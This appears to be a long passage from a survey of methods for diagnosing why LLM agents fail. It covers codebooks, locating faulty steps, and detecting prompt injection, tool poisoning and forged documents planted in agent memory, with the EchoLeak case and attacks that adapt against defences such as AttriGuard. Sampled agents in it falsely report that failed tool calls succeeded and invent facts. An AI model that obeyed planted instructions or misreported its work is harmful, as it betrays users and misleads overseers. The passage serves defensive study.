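Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, use a fixed order of questions to settle cases in which several labels fit the same step. Their benchmark has 596 traces, mostly synthetic, and concerns mistakes with serious consequences, such as wrong payments or leaked data. For each risky step, the annotator asks:

1. Did the user authorise this action?
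2. Can the current system support it?
3. Does evidence support what the agent states about external facts?
4. Did the agent follow the required process, such as asking for confirmation?
5. Does the agent correctly track the state of the run?

The first question that identifies the direct failure decides the label. In one trace, an agent looks up the addresses of several hotels. One lookup times out, but the agent reports that it retrieved every address and invents the missing one. Wang and colleagues label this a factual violation because the main error is the made-up address. If an agent only reports that a failed tool call succeeded, they label it a state violation. The hotel agent made both errors, so its single label leaves out the false report of success.

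Wang and colleagues stress that the order does not rank severity. But it does affect the statistics, because a case that fits several categories is counted only under the earliest one. The counts for later categories are therefore too low, and another order could produce different shares from the same traces. In the invoice fraud, for example, a codebook that puts manipulation first and allows only one label would leave no record that the agent had also overlooked the verified account number. A shared order can also make annotators agree on a label when the choice between two labels is arbitrary.

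HINTBench has no question about attacks, because it covers only harmless instructions, valid tools and honest feedback. Its synthetic part contains only the 685 of 1,147 candidate traces that all three annotators accepted. This selection makes the labels cleaner but probably removes many of the ambiguous cases for which annotators most need rules.

### Categories that models write and revise

Open coding takes a lot of expert time, so some researchers have language models do part of the work. In *PreFlect* (2026), a model compared each new diagnosis with an existing list of planning errors and updated the list. People then removed categories that were too narrow or too closely tied to one task, leaving three types, including "insufficient constraint verification". In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a model summarised each trace on a "trajectory card"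 and then proposed reusable tags with evidence. The prompt already suggested tags such as "premature consensus" and "overconfidence", so their frequency may partly reflect the prompt.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. Their program, AdaMAST, builds a taxonomy from the traces of one system. Only three broad groups are fixed, each corresponding to a type of repair: changing the software around the agents, changing an agent's role, or supplying knowledge about the task. Models identify recurring behaviour in the traces, propose categories within these groups and remove duplicates. Four model annotators then label five held-out traces. If they disagree too often, the program merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. It can repeat the revision later if the system changes.

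Among taxonomies for six different domains, two shared on average only 14% of their combined categories, which suggests that a general list misses much of what goes wrong in a specific system. In one test, though, a specific taxonomy helped only slightly more than a general one. The coding agent SWE-agent solved 70% of a set of programming tasks when it checked its work against its own taxonomy, 68% with the general list MAST and 60% with free-text reflection, so most of the gain over free-text reflection came from having a list at all.

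Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among the four model annotators shows only that they can apply the categories consistently, since all four could make the same mistake. In a separate comparison on TRAIL's traces, their categories matched expert labels better than TRAIL's own categories did. But a taxonomy built from traces without attacks will probably lack a category for manipulation, and frequent revisions make it hard to compare failures from month to month unless someone relabels the old traces. A sensible compromise is to keep the four causes and outside faults as fixed categories and let a model propose subtypes within them.

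### Asking about outside faults first

Before blaming the agent, an investigator should check whether it could have passed the task. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they fixed the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking hardly changed. A benchmark can therefore rank agents well and still give misleading evidence about individual failures.

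Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built AutoTriage to separate failures of coding agents from defects in the task, such as ambiguous specifications, broken environments and tests that pass or fail unpredictably. They point out that training a model on such defects as if they were its own errors would corrupt what it learns. AutoTriage uses a judge that can investigate the run. Hu and colleagues tested three models as the judge, each with three levels of access: the text alone, read-only access, and a sandbox where it could execute code and run the tests. The best combination was GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox. In another version of the paper, its agreement with people was 90% as high as people's agreement with each other.

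Access to the sandbox helped some models more than others. Weaker models blamed the task too often and produced plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the root cause. Putting the outside-fault question first could make this bias worse, since a mistaken "yes" takes the blame away from the agent. Another reason for caution is that, in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, models seemed to detect far more defects when they only had to flag a task than when they had to identify the correct defect, with a gap of up to 54 percentage points.

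The annotator should therefore name a specific defect and show that it would make a correct attempt fail, for example by running a known solution that the grader rejects. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* has a similar rule for system failures. The trace must contain an explicit signal, such as a timeout or a refused connection, and the annotator must confirm that the agent's own malformed arguments were not the main cause.

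### A sample codebook

A short codebook for the invoice agent could combine these rules. The annotator answers all five questions in order and records every "yes". The first "yes" gives the primary cause and the others are contributing causes. If the trace lacks the evidence to answer a question, the annotator writes "unresolved", notes what is missing and treats any primary cause based on a later question as provisional.

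| Label | Question | Example | Rule for borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside fault | Would the task, grader, tool or environment have made a correct attempt fail? | The grader accepts only "1670.00" and the agent records "1,670". | Name the defect. Answer "no" if the agent's own malformed request caused the error. |
| 2. Manipulated input | Did someone alter or plant content that the agent read, and did this change what it did? | A fraudster replaces the bank details on the invoice. | A supplier's honest typing mistake is an outside fault. Answer "no" if the agent ignored the planted content. |
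| 3. Perception error | Was the necessary information genuine and in the agent's input, but did the agent miss or mistake it? | The agent reads a faint 8 as a 3. | Check the exact model input. If the scaffold cut the information out, consider an outside fault. |
| 4. Knowledge error | Did the agent read its input correctly but lack a necessary fact, rule or skill? | The agent does not know that a credit note reduces the amount due. | If the instructions contained the rule and the agent overlooked it, choose perception error. Count an inaccurate click on a correctly identified button as a missing skill. |
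| 5. Decision error | Did the agent have the information and knowledge but choose a worse action than one available to it? | The agent restates the policy on open warnings and pays anyway. | Look for evidence of both the information and the knowledge. Do not use this label for failures that are merely unexplained. |

In the invoice fraud, manipulated input is the primary cause. If the agent opened a file with the verified account number but overlooked it, a perception error is a contributing cause. If the agent noted the mismatch and the policy against paying in such cases in its reasoning but paid anyway, the contributing cause is a decision error.

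Knowledge and decision errors are harder to tell apart with only one trace. *Aegis* (2025) reports that models could apply a rule correctly in isolation but found it harder to follow when their input also contained other instructions and tool outputs. Breaking a rule is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not know it, and the annotator may have to leave question 4 unresolved until someone tests the agent on that rule separately.

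## Finding the step where the run went wrong

The annotator has to choose a particular mistake before the codebook's questions have definite answers. Suppose the invoice agent misreads the faint 8 as a 3 at step 4. At step 9 the payment system warns that the total is lower than the one on the purchase order. The agent restates the policy of holding such payments, but at step 10 it pays £1,170 anyway. An annotator could correctly record a perception error at step 4 or a decision error at step 10, and would recommend a different repair for each.

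Most failed runs offer many more steps to choose from. For Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators went through 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total. A step counted as an error only if all three independently marked it and cited evidence. They found 381 errors, almost eight per run, and earlier researchers had named just one in each run as critical. The other 331 had three different fates:

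- The agent later repaired 205 of them (61.9%).
- Another 104 (31.4%) persisted, meaning that a later step still relied on the wrong content.
- The remaining 22 (6.6%) lay dormant. In one case the agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the count.

These shares are approximate, because the annotators' kappa for what became of each error was only 0.378. Such low agreement is hard to reconcile with the stated rule of keeping a label only when all three annotators agreed, since the three groups include all 331 errors. Even so, an annotator who stopped at the first visible mistake could easily blame the failure on one that the agent had already corrected.

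### Three definitions of the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) equal 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a step t at which the agent made a mistake. Replace its action with a correct one, leave every earlier step unchanged, and let the later steps follow from the change. Call the resulting run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step t is decisive if

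Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

Several steps can meet this condition. If C(τ) is the set of these steps, the principal cause is the earliest, t* = min C(τ). In a system with several agents, the agent that acted at t* is responsible.

Which mistakes count as decisive depends on what the agent is assumed to do after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that its later actions are correct too. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, even one that the agent repaired, because a run that goes perfectly from step 3 onwards will usually succeed. If we instead assume the agent carries on as usual, a repaired mistake no longer counts as decisive, since correcting it changes little. But the result then depends partly on chance, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. There may also be no decisive step, because if two independent mistakes would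 each have ruined the run, correcting only one of them doesn't save it.

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark around this definition. Of its 184 failed runs, 126 come from teams that Captain-Agent assembled, one run per team, and 58 come from Magentic-One. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named the responsible agent, the step and the reason for each run. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed those cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total. Causes were sometimes hard to tell apart. If a browsing agent came back without a fact, the experts had to visit the websites to see whether the fact was missing there or the agent had failed to find it.

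The *AgentRx* annotators look for a different step, the first failure from which the agent does not recover. They mark every failure in the run, including those the agent later repairs, and then work back from the final failure to find this one. In one customer-service run, the agent broke policy at step 3 by describing a shop's T-shirts without first checking the customer's identity. At step 7 it miscounted the shirts available. The agent did check the customer's identity before giving out personal information, so the annotators chose the miscount. That choice changed the attributed cause from a broken rule to a misread tool output. The researchers call such failures "unrecoverable", but the annotation shows only that the agent did not recover, not that recovery was impossible.

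A third target is the earliest deviation of the state. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) look for the point where the error that later caused the failure first entered the agent's plan, its beliefs or the systems it works on. This can be a step that did no visible harm at the time, such as writing a plan with a false assumption in it.

| Target | Question for the annotator | Does a repaired mistake count? | Main difficulty |
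|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | What is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success? | It can, if the annotator assumes that all later steps go well | The answer depends on an imagined run |
| First failure without recovery | What is the earliest failure that the agent never overcame? | No | Annotators must agree on what counts as recovery |
| Earliest deviation | Where did the wrong belief, plan or data first enter? | No, because it did not lead to the failure | The search may reach back to a vague early assumption |

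### One run, two faulty steps

The AgentRx benchmark shares 44 runs with Who&When, all of them by Magentic-One. The two groups of annotators named the same step in only 16. In one of the other 28, the system had to extract time spans from documents and compare them. Magentic-One's coordinator is called the Orchestrator, and its team includes WebSurfer for browsing and FileSurfer for reading files. The run went as follows:

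1. At step 3, WebSurfer could not reliably open the documents.
2. At steps 13 and 17, WebSurfer failed to download a PDF and search it, as the Orchestrator had instructed.
3. The Orchestrator acknowledged that information was missing and switched to FileSurfer.
4. At step 33, FileSurfer had already downloaded the paper to one location but tried to open it at another, under the made-up name "path_to_july_2020_paper.pdf". The run never got past this.

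The Who&When annotators chose step 3 and called for better fallbacks and search strategies. The *AgentRx* annotators chose step 33, reasoning that the system already had a fallback and had used it successfully.

The cause depends on which step is treated as the point where the run went wrong. At step 3, the problem was access to the documents. This was an outside fault if the website caused it, or a knowledge error if WebSurfer lacked the skill to use the site. At step 33, an agent invented a file path. This was a perception error if FileSurfer missed the real path in its input, but the mistake began with the Orchestrator if its message contained the invented path. We can't tell which happened because the log doesn't include the agents' inputs.

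The AgentRx paper presents the choice of step 3 as a misdiagnosis, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' definition. If WebSurfer had read the documents, the system would not have needed FileSurfer, and the run might well have succeeded. The two groups were answering different questions, and step 33 is the more useful answer for a developer here because the system could work around the problem at step 3 but not the one at step 33.

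The AgentRx rule can also select an early step. In another run, the annotators marked 22 failures and blamed the first, at step 5, where WebSurfer did not find the arrival times that the task required. The system never obtained them, and the Orchestrator spent much of the run proposing to ask for them by email.

Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their target, the earliest deviation, with the step labelled in Who&When for 88 runs. The two matched in 40 runs. The deviation came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it came earlier, the plan or the list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agents acted on it at the labelled step. Under Zhang and colleagues' own rule, the earlier step is arguably the correct label in such cases, since correcting the plan might also have made the run succeed. Their annotators probably chose the point where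 the mistake became visible. When the deviation came later, the labelled step was in most cases a real error that the agents had repaired.

Errors entered these runs early, at a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 failures, 42% began with a wrong choice despite adequate information, 26% with a fabricated fact or result, and 11% with an observation that the agent misread or dropped. The misreadings took longer to surface than the fabrications, a median of 8.5 steps compared with five, but there were only ten misreadings. The 42% may include knowledge errors, as may CUADebug's largest category. The language model Claude assigned all these labels using a written protocol. Wang, Wen and colleagues report no figures on how often people agreed with the labels, and they did not re-run the agents.

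A text search that did not rely on Claude's labels found an external fault that the step labels had hidden. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the Orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The Who&When annotators had attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the Orchestrator. Those agents may well have made mistakes before the crash, but the annotators had to name an agent and a step, so they could not record that the software produced the answer.

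### Tracing backwards from the failed result

To find the step by hand, annotators usually begin at the end. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, set out the procedure for coding agents:

1. Start with the output of the failing test.
2. Find the preceding step whose action or output produced the error.
3. Ask which earlier decision led to that step.
4. Repeat until the preceding steps contain no error, or until the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.
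5. Label the type of error at the step where the chain ends.

Each annotator receives the reference solution and can enter the agent's environment. The same person labels all the runs on a given task, which makes it easier to see where one agent went wrong and another did not. A setup step that fails because of a network timeout counts against the agent only if the agent could have avoided the problem. An ambiguous step, such as a partly correct code change, counts as incorrect by default. This keeps the labels consistent but biases them towards blaming the agent.

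The same procedure works outside coding. In a run that Qi and colleagues describe, an airline customer wanted to change flights and to consider a business-class upgrade within a budget of $200. A series of payments failed from step 33 to step 43, and the run ended with the agent transferring the customer to a human. The cause was an error at step 27, where the agent requested business class but entered the economy price for the return flight. The system charged the business fare for both flights, $725 in all, which was more than the customer's gift card held. An annotator who traced the problem back only as far as the failed payments would suspect the payment system.

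The agent made that request because at step 25 it had offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although its instructions required every flight in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The agent had also made an earlier mistake at step 13, when it left a $30 insurance fee out of its sums. Correcting the sums would not have prevented the impossible upgrade offer, so the failure traces back to step 25, which the human annotators also chose. Because the rule was in the instructions, the cause is more likely a perception or decision error than a knowledge error. To tell which, we would need evidence in the trace of whether the agent had noticed the rule.

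Annotators who work backwards know how the run ended, so reasonable exploration can look like a mistake to them. To limit this, *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) marks a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is considering several hypotheses. Omissions are harder to place because a check that the agent never made has no step, so the annotator has to decide when it was due.

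### Replacing the step and resuming the run

Backward tracing produces a hypothesis about which step caused the failure. Annotators can test it by correcting that step and resuming the run. Wang, Xie and Huo did this for a random 30 of the 102 failed coding runs in their benchmark. For each run, the annotators wrote a corrected version of the step they had blamed, such as a sound diagnosis or a repaired code edit, without consulting the reference solution. They left everything before that step unchanged and resumed the agent under the same settings. All 30 runs then succeeded.

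Wang, Xie and Huo caution that this does not prove the step was the only cause. It supports the narrower claim that the step lay on a causal path to the failure. In the invoice run at the start of this section, the test would probably succeed either if the total were corrected at step 4 or if the payment were held at step 10.

There are other reasons not to read too much into the perfect score. With only 30 runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 90%. The runs were also unusually clear cases. From 500 candidates, the researchers removed those with ambiguous tasks or tests of unstated requirements. They then kept only runs with exactly one failing test, because several failures may reflect separate mistakes. Finally, a person who replaces a faulty code edit with a correct one has supplied much of the answer, and in 43 of the 102 runs the blamed step occurred while the agent was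 writing its code change.

Two comparisons would make the test more informative. Resuming the runs without any correction would show how many succeed by luck. Correcting other steps would show whether the chosen step matters more than those around it, and whether an earlier correction would also have worked.

A weaker form of the test gives the agent the diagnosis as a hint and lets it start again. Li, Yao and colleagues did this under the original limits on steps and tokens, and more of the failed runs succeeded with every model they tried. But an agent may benefit from any sensible advice, even if it doesn't name the right step. In a similar experiment by Qi and colleagues, hints from their diagnostic program raised the average success rate from 78.1% to 88.9%, while feedback based on a general reflection on the failed run raised it to 85.3%.

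Even if replacing a step fixes the run, it does not show why the agent got that step wrong. The corrected step contains the right payment whether the agent misread the total, did not know the rule on credit notes, or made a bad decision. To tell these causes apart, an investigator has to change something narrower, such as the sharpness of the scan or the wording of the instructions.

### One faulty step or several

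*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim, et al., 2026) argues that for many failures, there is more than one valid answer to where the run went wrong, because analysts differ on what a correct run would have looked like. For example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The first would fault the decision to write code, and the second would look for a different mistake.

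MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, contains 289 runs. Three experts independently judged every step, explained each failure they marked and described what the agent should have done. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on which strategy was right. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

The experts did disagree, but naming a single main mistake is probably easier than these figures suggest. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so two who agreed on the most serious error could still differ over minor ones. When Qi and colleagues asked annotators for just one step, agreement was almost perfect on customer-service runs, though the annotators had first seen suggestions from three models.

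The practical reply to In and colleagues is that debugging needs one place to start. If a developer changes the plan, the browsing tool and the payment rules all at once, they can't tell from the next run which change helped. Zhang and colleagues' rule of taking the earliest decisive step gives annotators a consistent way to choose among candidates. But the earliest step is not always the best place for a repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run ended, and that agents acted on it in only seven. A check that made the agent deal with such evidence might catch many early mistakes, including some that no developer had foreseen.

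In and colleagues also rank the steps for debugging by how many experts marked them, giving the highest priority to those that all three marked. This offers a starting point without discarding the steps that fewer experts marked. But the number of votes doesn't measure how much correcting a step would help. Measuring that would require intervention tests on the leading candidates.

An annotator can record one step as the starting point and list the other plausible steps with the cause at each, as with primary and contributing causes. Which step is chosen matters little for the repair if they all share a cause. If the causes differ, as they do for the misread total and the ignored warning, the developer may need to fix both.

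## Checking whether the input had been manipulated

Suppose an annotator has traced the invoice agent's failure to the step where it paid £1,670 into the wrong account. The agent copied the account number accurately and got the sum right, so nothing in the step itself looks like a mistake. The annotator then has to check whether someone changed what the agent read.

### Planted facts and planted instructions

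An attacker can plant a false fact or an instruction in the agent's input. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false fact in which the cheapest flight costs ₹5,000, but an attacker changes the price in the search tool's output to ₹8,000 and the agent reports the higher price. A careful agent would have done the same. The annotator therefore records manipulated input as the only cause, unless the agent could also see the true price or had skipped a check that its instructions required. Apart from the attacker, responsibility falls on whoever runs the tool or decides which sources the agent may trust.

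When an attacker plants an instruction in the input, the agent also errs by obeying it. In another example from Nag and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of some emails, and the agent carries out a command hidden in one of them. Manipulated input is still the primary cause, but the annotator adds a contributing error. It is a perception error if the agent mistook the sender's text for a request from its user, and a decision error if the agent knew the text wasn't from its user and complied anyway. The developer shares responsibility because the attack would have done no harm if the model had kept to its user's request.

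An attack in the trace doesn't prove that the attack caused the failure. Nag and colleagues use the label "safe by incompetence" for agents that escape an attack only because they fail to understand the task. They applied it to Llama 3.3 70B on five of nine tasks, though with one run per task and a single judge model. In such cases the attacker's text may have had no effect, and the annotator should look for another cause.

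The harmful action can also be the wrong step to blame. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer's message contains a planted demand for a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the refund, pays it and sends a polite reply. The payment only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

### Replacing the suspect content

To test whether the content changed the action, an investigator can proceed as follows:

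1. Compare what the agent received with a trusted copy, such as the register of verified account numbers.
2. Replace the suspect content with a neutral version. For a false fact this is the true value, and for an instruction it is harmless text.
3. Remove any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the suspect content.
4. Resume the run several times, both with the replacement and with the original, because the agent may act differently by chance.
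5. Compare how often the harmful action occurs.

AgentAudit automates the first step in simulated environments. The environment stores the true answer where the agent can't see it. One score measures whether the tool's output matches that answer, and another measures whether the agent's reply matches the tool's output. If the tool returns $5,000 and the agent reports $1,000, the agent made the error. If the tool's figure is false and the agent repeats it, the content was wrong before the agent received it. Outside a simulation, there may be no trusted copy to compare with.

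The third step, from *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), is to replace the agent's reasoning that follows the suspect content with a placeholder. An agent that has accepted a planted instruction usually writes a justification for obeying it. If that justification stays in the record, the agent may repeat the harmful action even after the instruction is removed, and the investigator would then wrongly clear the suspect content.

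The expected result of removing the manipulation depends on the kind of attack. If the attack planted an instruction, the agent should no longer take the harmful action. If it supplied a false account number, the agent should still pay, but into the right account, so an investigator who checked only whether a payment took place would miss the change.

When the model's probabilities are available, the effect can also be expressed as a number. Kim and colleagues remove one part X of the context C and measure how much less likely the action Y becomes:

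Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose the probability of a transfer is 0.60 with the full context, 0.55 without the user's request and 0.01 without a certain email. The request's influence score is then about 0.1 and the email's is about 4.1. In normal runs on the benchmark AgentDojo, the user's request had the most influence on high-stakes actions. In successful attacks, its influence fell sharply and a single piece of outside content had far more. Kim and colleagues caution that a low score for the request is not enough to infer an attack, because an agent that lacks the ability to do the task can also lose track of the request. A single piece of outside content must also have far more influence than the request.

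### Attributing a single action

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, define two kinds of tool call. A call is intent-supported if the user's task justifies it, given the run so far. It is observation-driven if producing it required influence from outside content beyond what the task warrants. An agent may use a web page to learn a price, for example, but the page should not decide that the agent sends an email. He and colleagues measure this influence on a call c as its control effect:

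CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the outside content, and p₀(c) is what that probability would be if the same content could supply facts but not steer the agent. A large control effect means the call is observation-driven.

Nobody can measure p₀ directly, so AttriGuard approximates it by having the agent attempt each step a second time. A language model first rewrites the outside content to weaken its influence on the agent. It turns structures that look like tool calls into plain sentences, and commands into reports, so that an order to send a document becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send it. The agent then chooses again from the rewritten content, with its earlier actions held fixed so that the two attempts don't diverge. If the agent proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard allows the original.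 Otherwise, it blocks the original as a likely attack.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 882 attacks from AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Without a defence, the two most effective attack styles each succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash about 33% of the time. With AttriGuard, none of the four styles succeeded against any of the four models. On a sample of 61 cases, attackers who knew the defence and could refine their text across 200 attempts succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama 3.3 70B. All of these successful attacks got the agent to visit a website, which could pass for a sensible part of the user's task.

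AttriGuard also raised false alarms. With no attack present, Llama's completion rate on travel tasks fell by about 20 percentage points because its choices on long tasks varied between the two attempts. A call that disappears on the second attempt is therefore evidence of manipulation but not proof. The experiments measured how well AttriGuard blocks attacks, not how often it identifies the cause of a failure.

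The method would probably give the wrong answer for this report's invoice fraud. The rewriting keeps facts intact, including the false account number, so the agent would propose the same payment again and AttriGuard would treat it as supported by the user. He and colleagues exclude cases where the user lets outside content fully determine the detail the attacker wants to control, and they acknowledge that causal attribution can't verify whether such content is authentic. Only the comparison with a trusted copy can expose this kind of fraud.

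### Finding the passage that drove the action

In a long run the investigator may not know which content to suspect. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, narrow the search in two stages. They first divide the run into components, each a single observation or action, and reveal these to the model one at a time. After each component they calculate how likely the model is to take the action under investigation, a. The gain from component i is

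gᵢ = log p(a | components 1 to i) − log p(a | components 1 to i−1)

A large gain marks a component that pushed the model towards the action. Within that component, each sentence s receives the sum of two scores:

- **Drop** is the fall in the action's log-probability when s is removed, which indicates whether the sentence was necessary.
- **Hold** is the action's log-probability given s alone, minus its log-probability given the whole context up to that point. It indicates whether the sentence was sufficient.

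In one case, a personal assistant reads an email at its user's request and then sends the user's private address to a stranger. The email had the highest gain of any component, and its planted instruction scored highest among the sentences.

Across all the cases, human annotators had also chosen the top-ranked sentence 94% of the time. Removing sentences one by one and measuring only the drop achieved 81%. These figures come from only eight runs, which the researchers constructed with one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The five annotators did not re-run the agent when judging which sentences had probably mattered, so the score measures agreement with people and not with an intervention test.

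A high score doesn't mean that a sentence is malicious, either. In another case, an agent correctly answered questions about a memo, and the lines containing the answers scored highest within the memo. Investigators can use this kind of attribution to decide where to look, but they still need the trusted copy to show that the content is false.

### Poisoned memory mistaken for a bad model

Manipulation is harder to recognise when the planted content looks like company policy and arrived weeks before the failure. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Misattribution Gap*, using three agents that prepare reports from a shared document store. Someone with permission to upload files adds a forged policy that calls for customer identifiers in reports, which the real rules forbid. In later sessions the agents retrieve the forgery and follow it. A classifier trained to detect poisoned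 memory raised no alarm at any of 508 checkpoints.

Ahad and colleagues then applied the three attribution methods from Who&When, a benchmark of multi-agent failures, to 64 of these failures, all caused by the forgery.

| Method | Verdicts on 64 failures |
|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 32 blamed memory, 32 blamed the model |
| Searching the log by halves | 64 blamed the model |
| Reading step by step | 64 ambiguous |

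Only one of the three attribution methods blamed the model in all 64 cases, although the paper's summary reports this as the result for the whole attribution system. The methods were also designed to identify the responsible agent and step, not to choose between memory and model. Still, none of them reliably found the cause. A company that wrongly blamed the model would pay to retrain it, but the forgery would stay in the memory store and the violations would return.

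Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that someone who examines only the model and its session logs cannot tell poisoned memory from bad training. They argue that a badly trained agent with clean memory could produce any series of logs that an agent with poisoned memory produces. The proof doesn't cover tests that change the memory, and the logs can still help in practice. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's reasoning cited the forged document as its authority, so an investigator who had kept that reasoning would know which document to verify.

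Their own test removes documents one at a time, starting with those that the agents retrieve most often, and re-runs the system after each removal. It identifies the first document whose removal stops the violation as the cause. This found the forgery in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where the violation could be reproduced. In the other three, one model kept including patient identifiers after the forgery was removed, apparently because it was copying the practice from its own stored reports. The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but it stops at once if it finds no violation, so it couldn't have raised one in any scenario without a violation. An attacker might defeat the test by spreading the false policy over several documents, since removing any single document could leave the violation in place.

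*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that store and reuse their own experience, recommends identifying the point at which stored content gained a new role. In the forged-policy case, this happened when the store accepted an outsider's upload as a trusted document. A check would have helped most at the upload, although the violation appeared much later in a report.

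### Error detectors under attack

Some developers try to catch mistakes with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its next tool call is wrong. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on runs without attacks and tested them on held-out tasks with and without attacks. They compared the probes with simpler signals, including the model's uncertainty about each word fragment of the call. The table gives the probability that each detector rated a wrong call as riskier than a correct one. The first number is for the probe, the second is for uncertainty, and 0.5 is chance.

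| Condition | GLM 9B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
| Prompt injection | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.76 |
| System override | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.43 / 0.76 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.76 |

The probes stayed about as accurate under prompt injection and tool poisoning, though they had not been very accurate to begin with. Under system override, the probe for the largest model fell below chance, so it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. Only that model's differences under system override remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study covers three fairly small models and one benchmark, so larger models may behave differently.

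Uncertainty was more reliable under attack, with about the same accuracy as without one. But a high value only suggests that the call is wrong, so the investigator still has to find out whether an attacker was responsible.

### EchoLeak and the limits of outside access

Most of these tests require access that outsiders don't have. Ezell and colleagues examined what the public could learn about EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email made Microsoft's Copilot reveal private data without any action by the user. Researchers had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could conclude that an attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read, and that the software around the model had neither caught the request nor stopped the data from leaving.

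That is enough to label the primary cause as manipulated input. The advisories did not describe how the filters worked or which kinds of email would trigger the failure. They also left open whether Copilot had recognised the hidden commands as foreign, so the codebook label for the contributing error is "unresolved".

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes how investigators' access limits what they can conclude about the cause of a failure. In its invented case, a financial firm's assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a planted instruction, a model update or weak controls on transactions. The firm has the logs and documents and can re-run the parts it controls, but it can't inspect the model. The model's provider can check the training data. A regulator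 who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much less confidence. If the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the behaviour may no longer be reproducible.

### Accident or attack

Even with full access, a trace can't show why the content was wrong. The agent sees the same kind of invoice whether the merchant mistyped its own account number or someone changed it to commit fraud. In both cases, the number differs from the verified register, and replacing it corrects the payment. The sample codebook classes an honest mistake as an outside fault and a fraud as manipulated input, so the label depends on intent. Content can also be wrong without anyone typing a false value, as when an outdated copy of a page's structure overrides a screen that the agent had read correctly.

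Planted instructions usually leave less doubt about intent, since few people would accidentally write an order to send private data to a stranger. But an agent could make the same error without an attacker if it acted on an honest email asking its human reader to forward a file.

Evidence of intent has to come from outside the trace. In the invoice case, the company could ask the merchant to confirm the number, find out who owns the account that received the money, and check who had logged into the merchant's email. For shared documents, it would need a record of who uploaded or edited each file. The document store that Ahad and colleagues studied kept no such record by default. They propose attaching a permanent label to every document from an outside source, which would let an investigator see where a forgery entered but not why.

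If this evidence is missing, the annotator can record that the content was already wrong when the agent received it and that it changed the agent's action, but leave open whether the cause was an outside fault or manipulated input. The company can still act on that finding, because paying only into verified accounts would protect it against both fraud and typing mistakes.

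## Checking whether the agent misread its input

Suppose the scanned invoice is genuine but the agent has paid £1,170 instead of £1,670. The agent may have misread the invoice total of £1,870 as £1,370, then subtracted the £200 credit note. It may also have made a subtraction error or used an out-of-date total from another file it had open. Unless the agent wrote down its working, the trace won't show which of these happened. Even a written "£1,370" doesn't prove that the agent misread the invoice, because it may have copied the figure from the other file.

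### Three tests for a misreading

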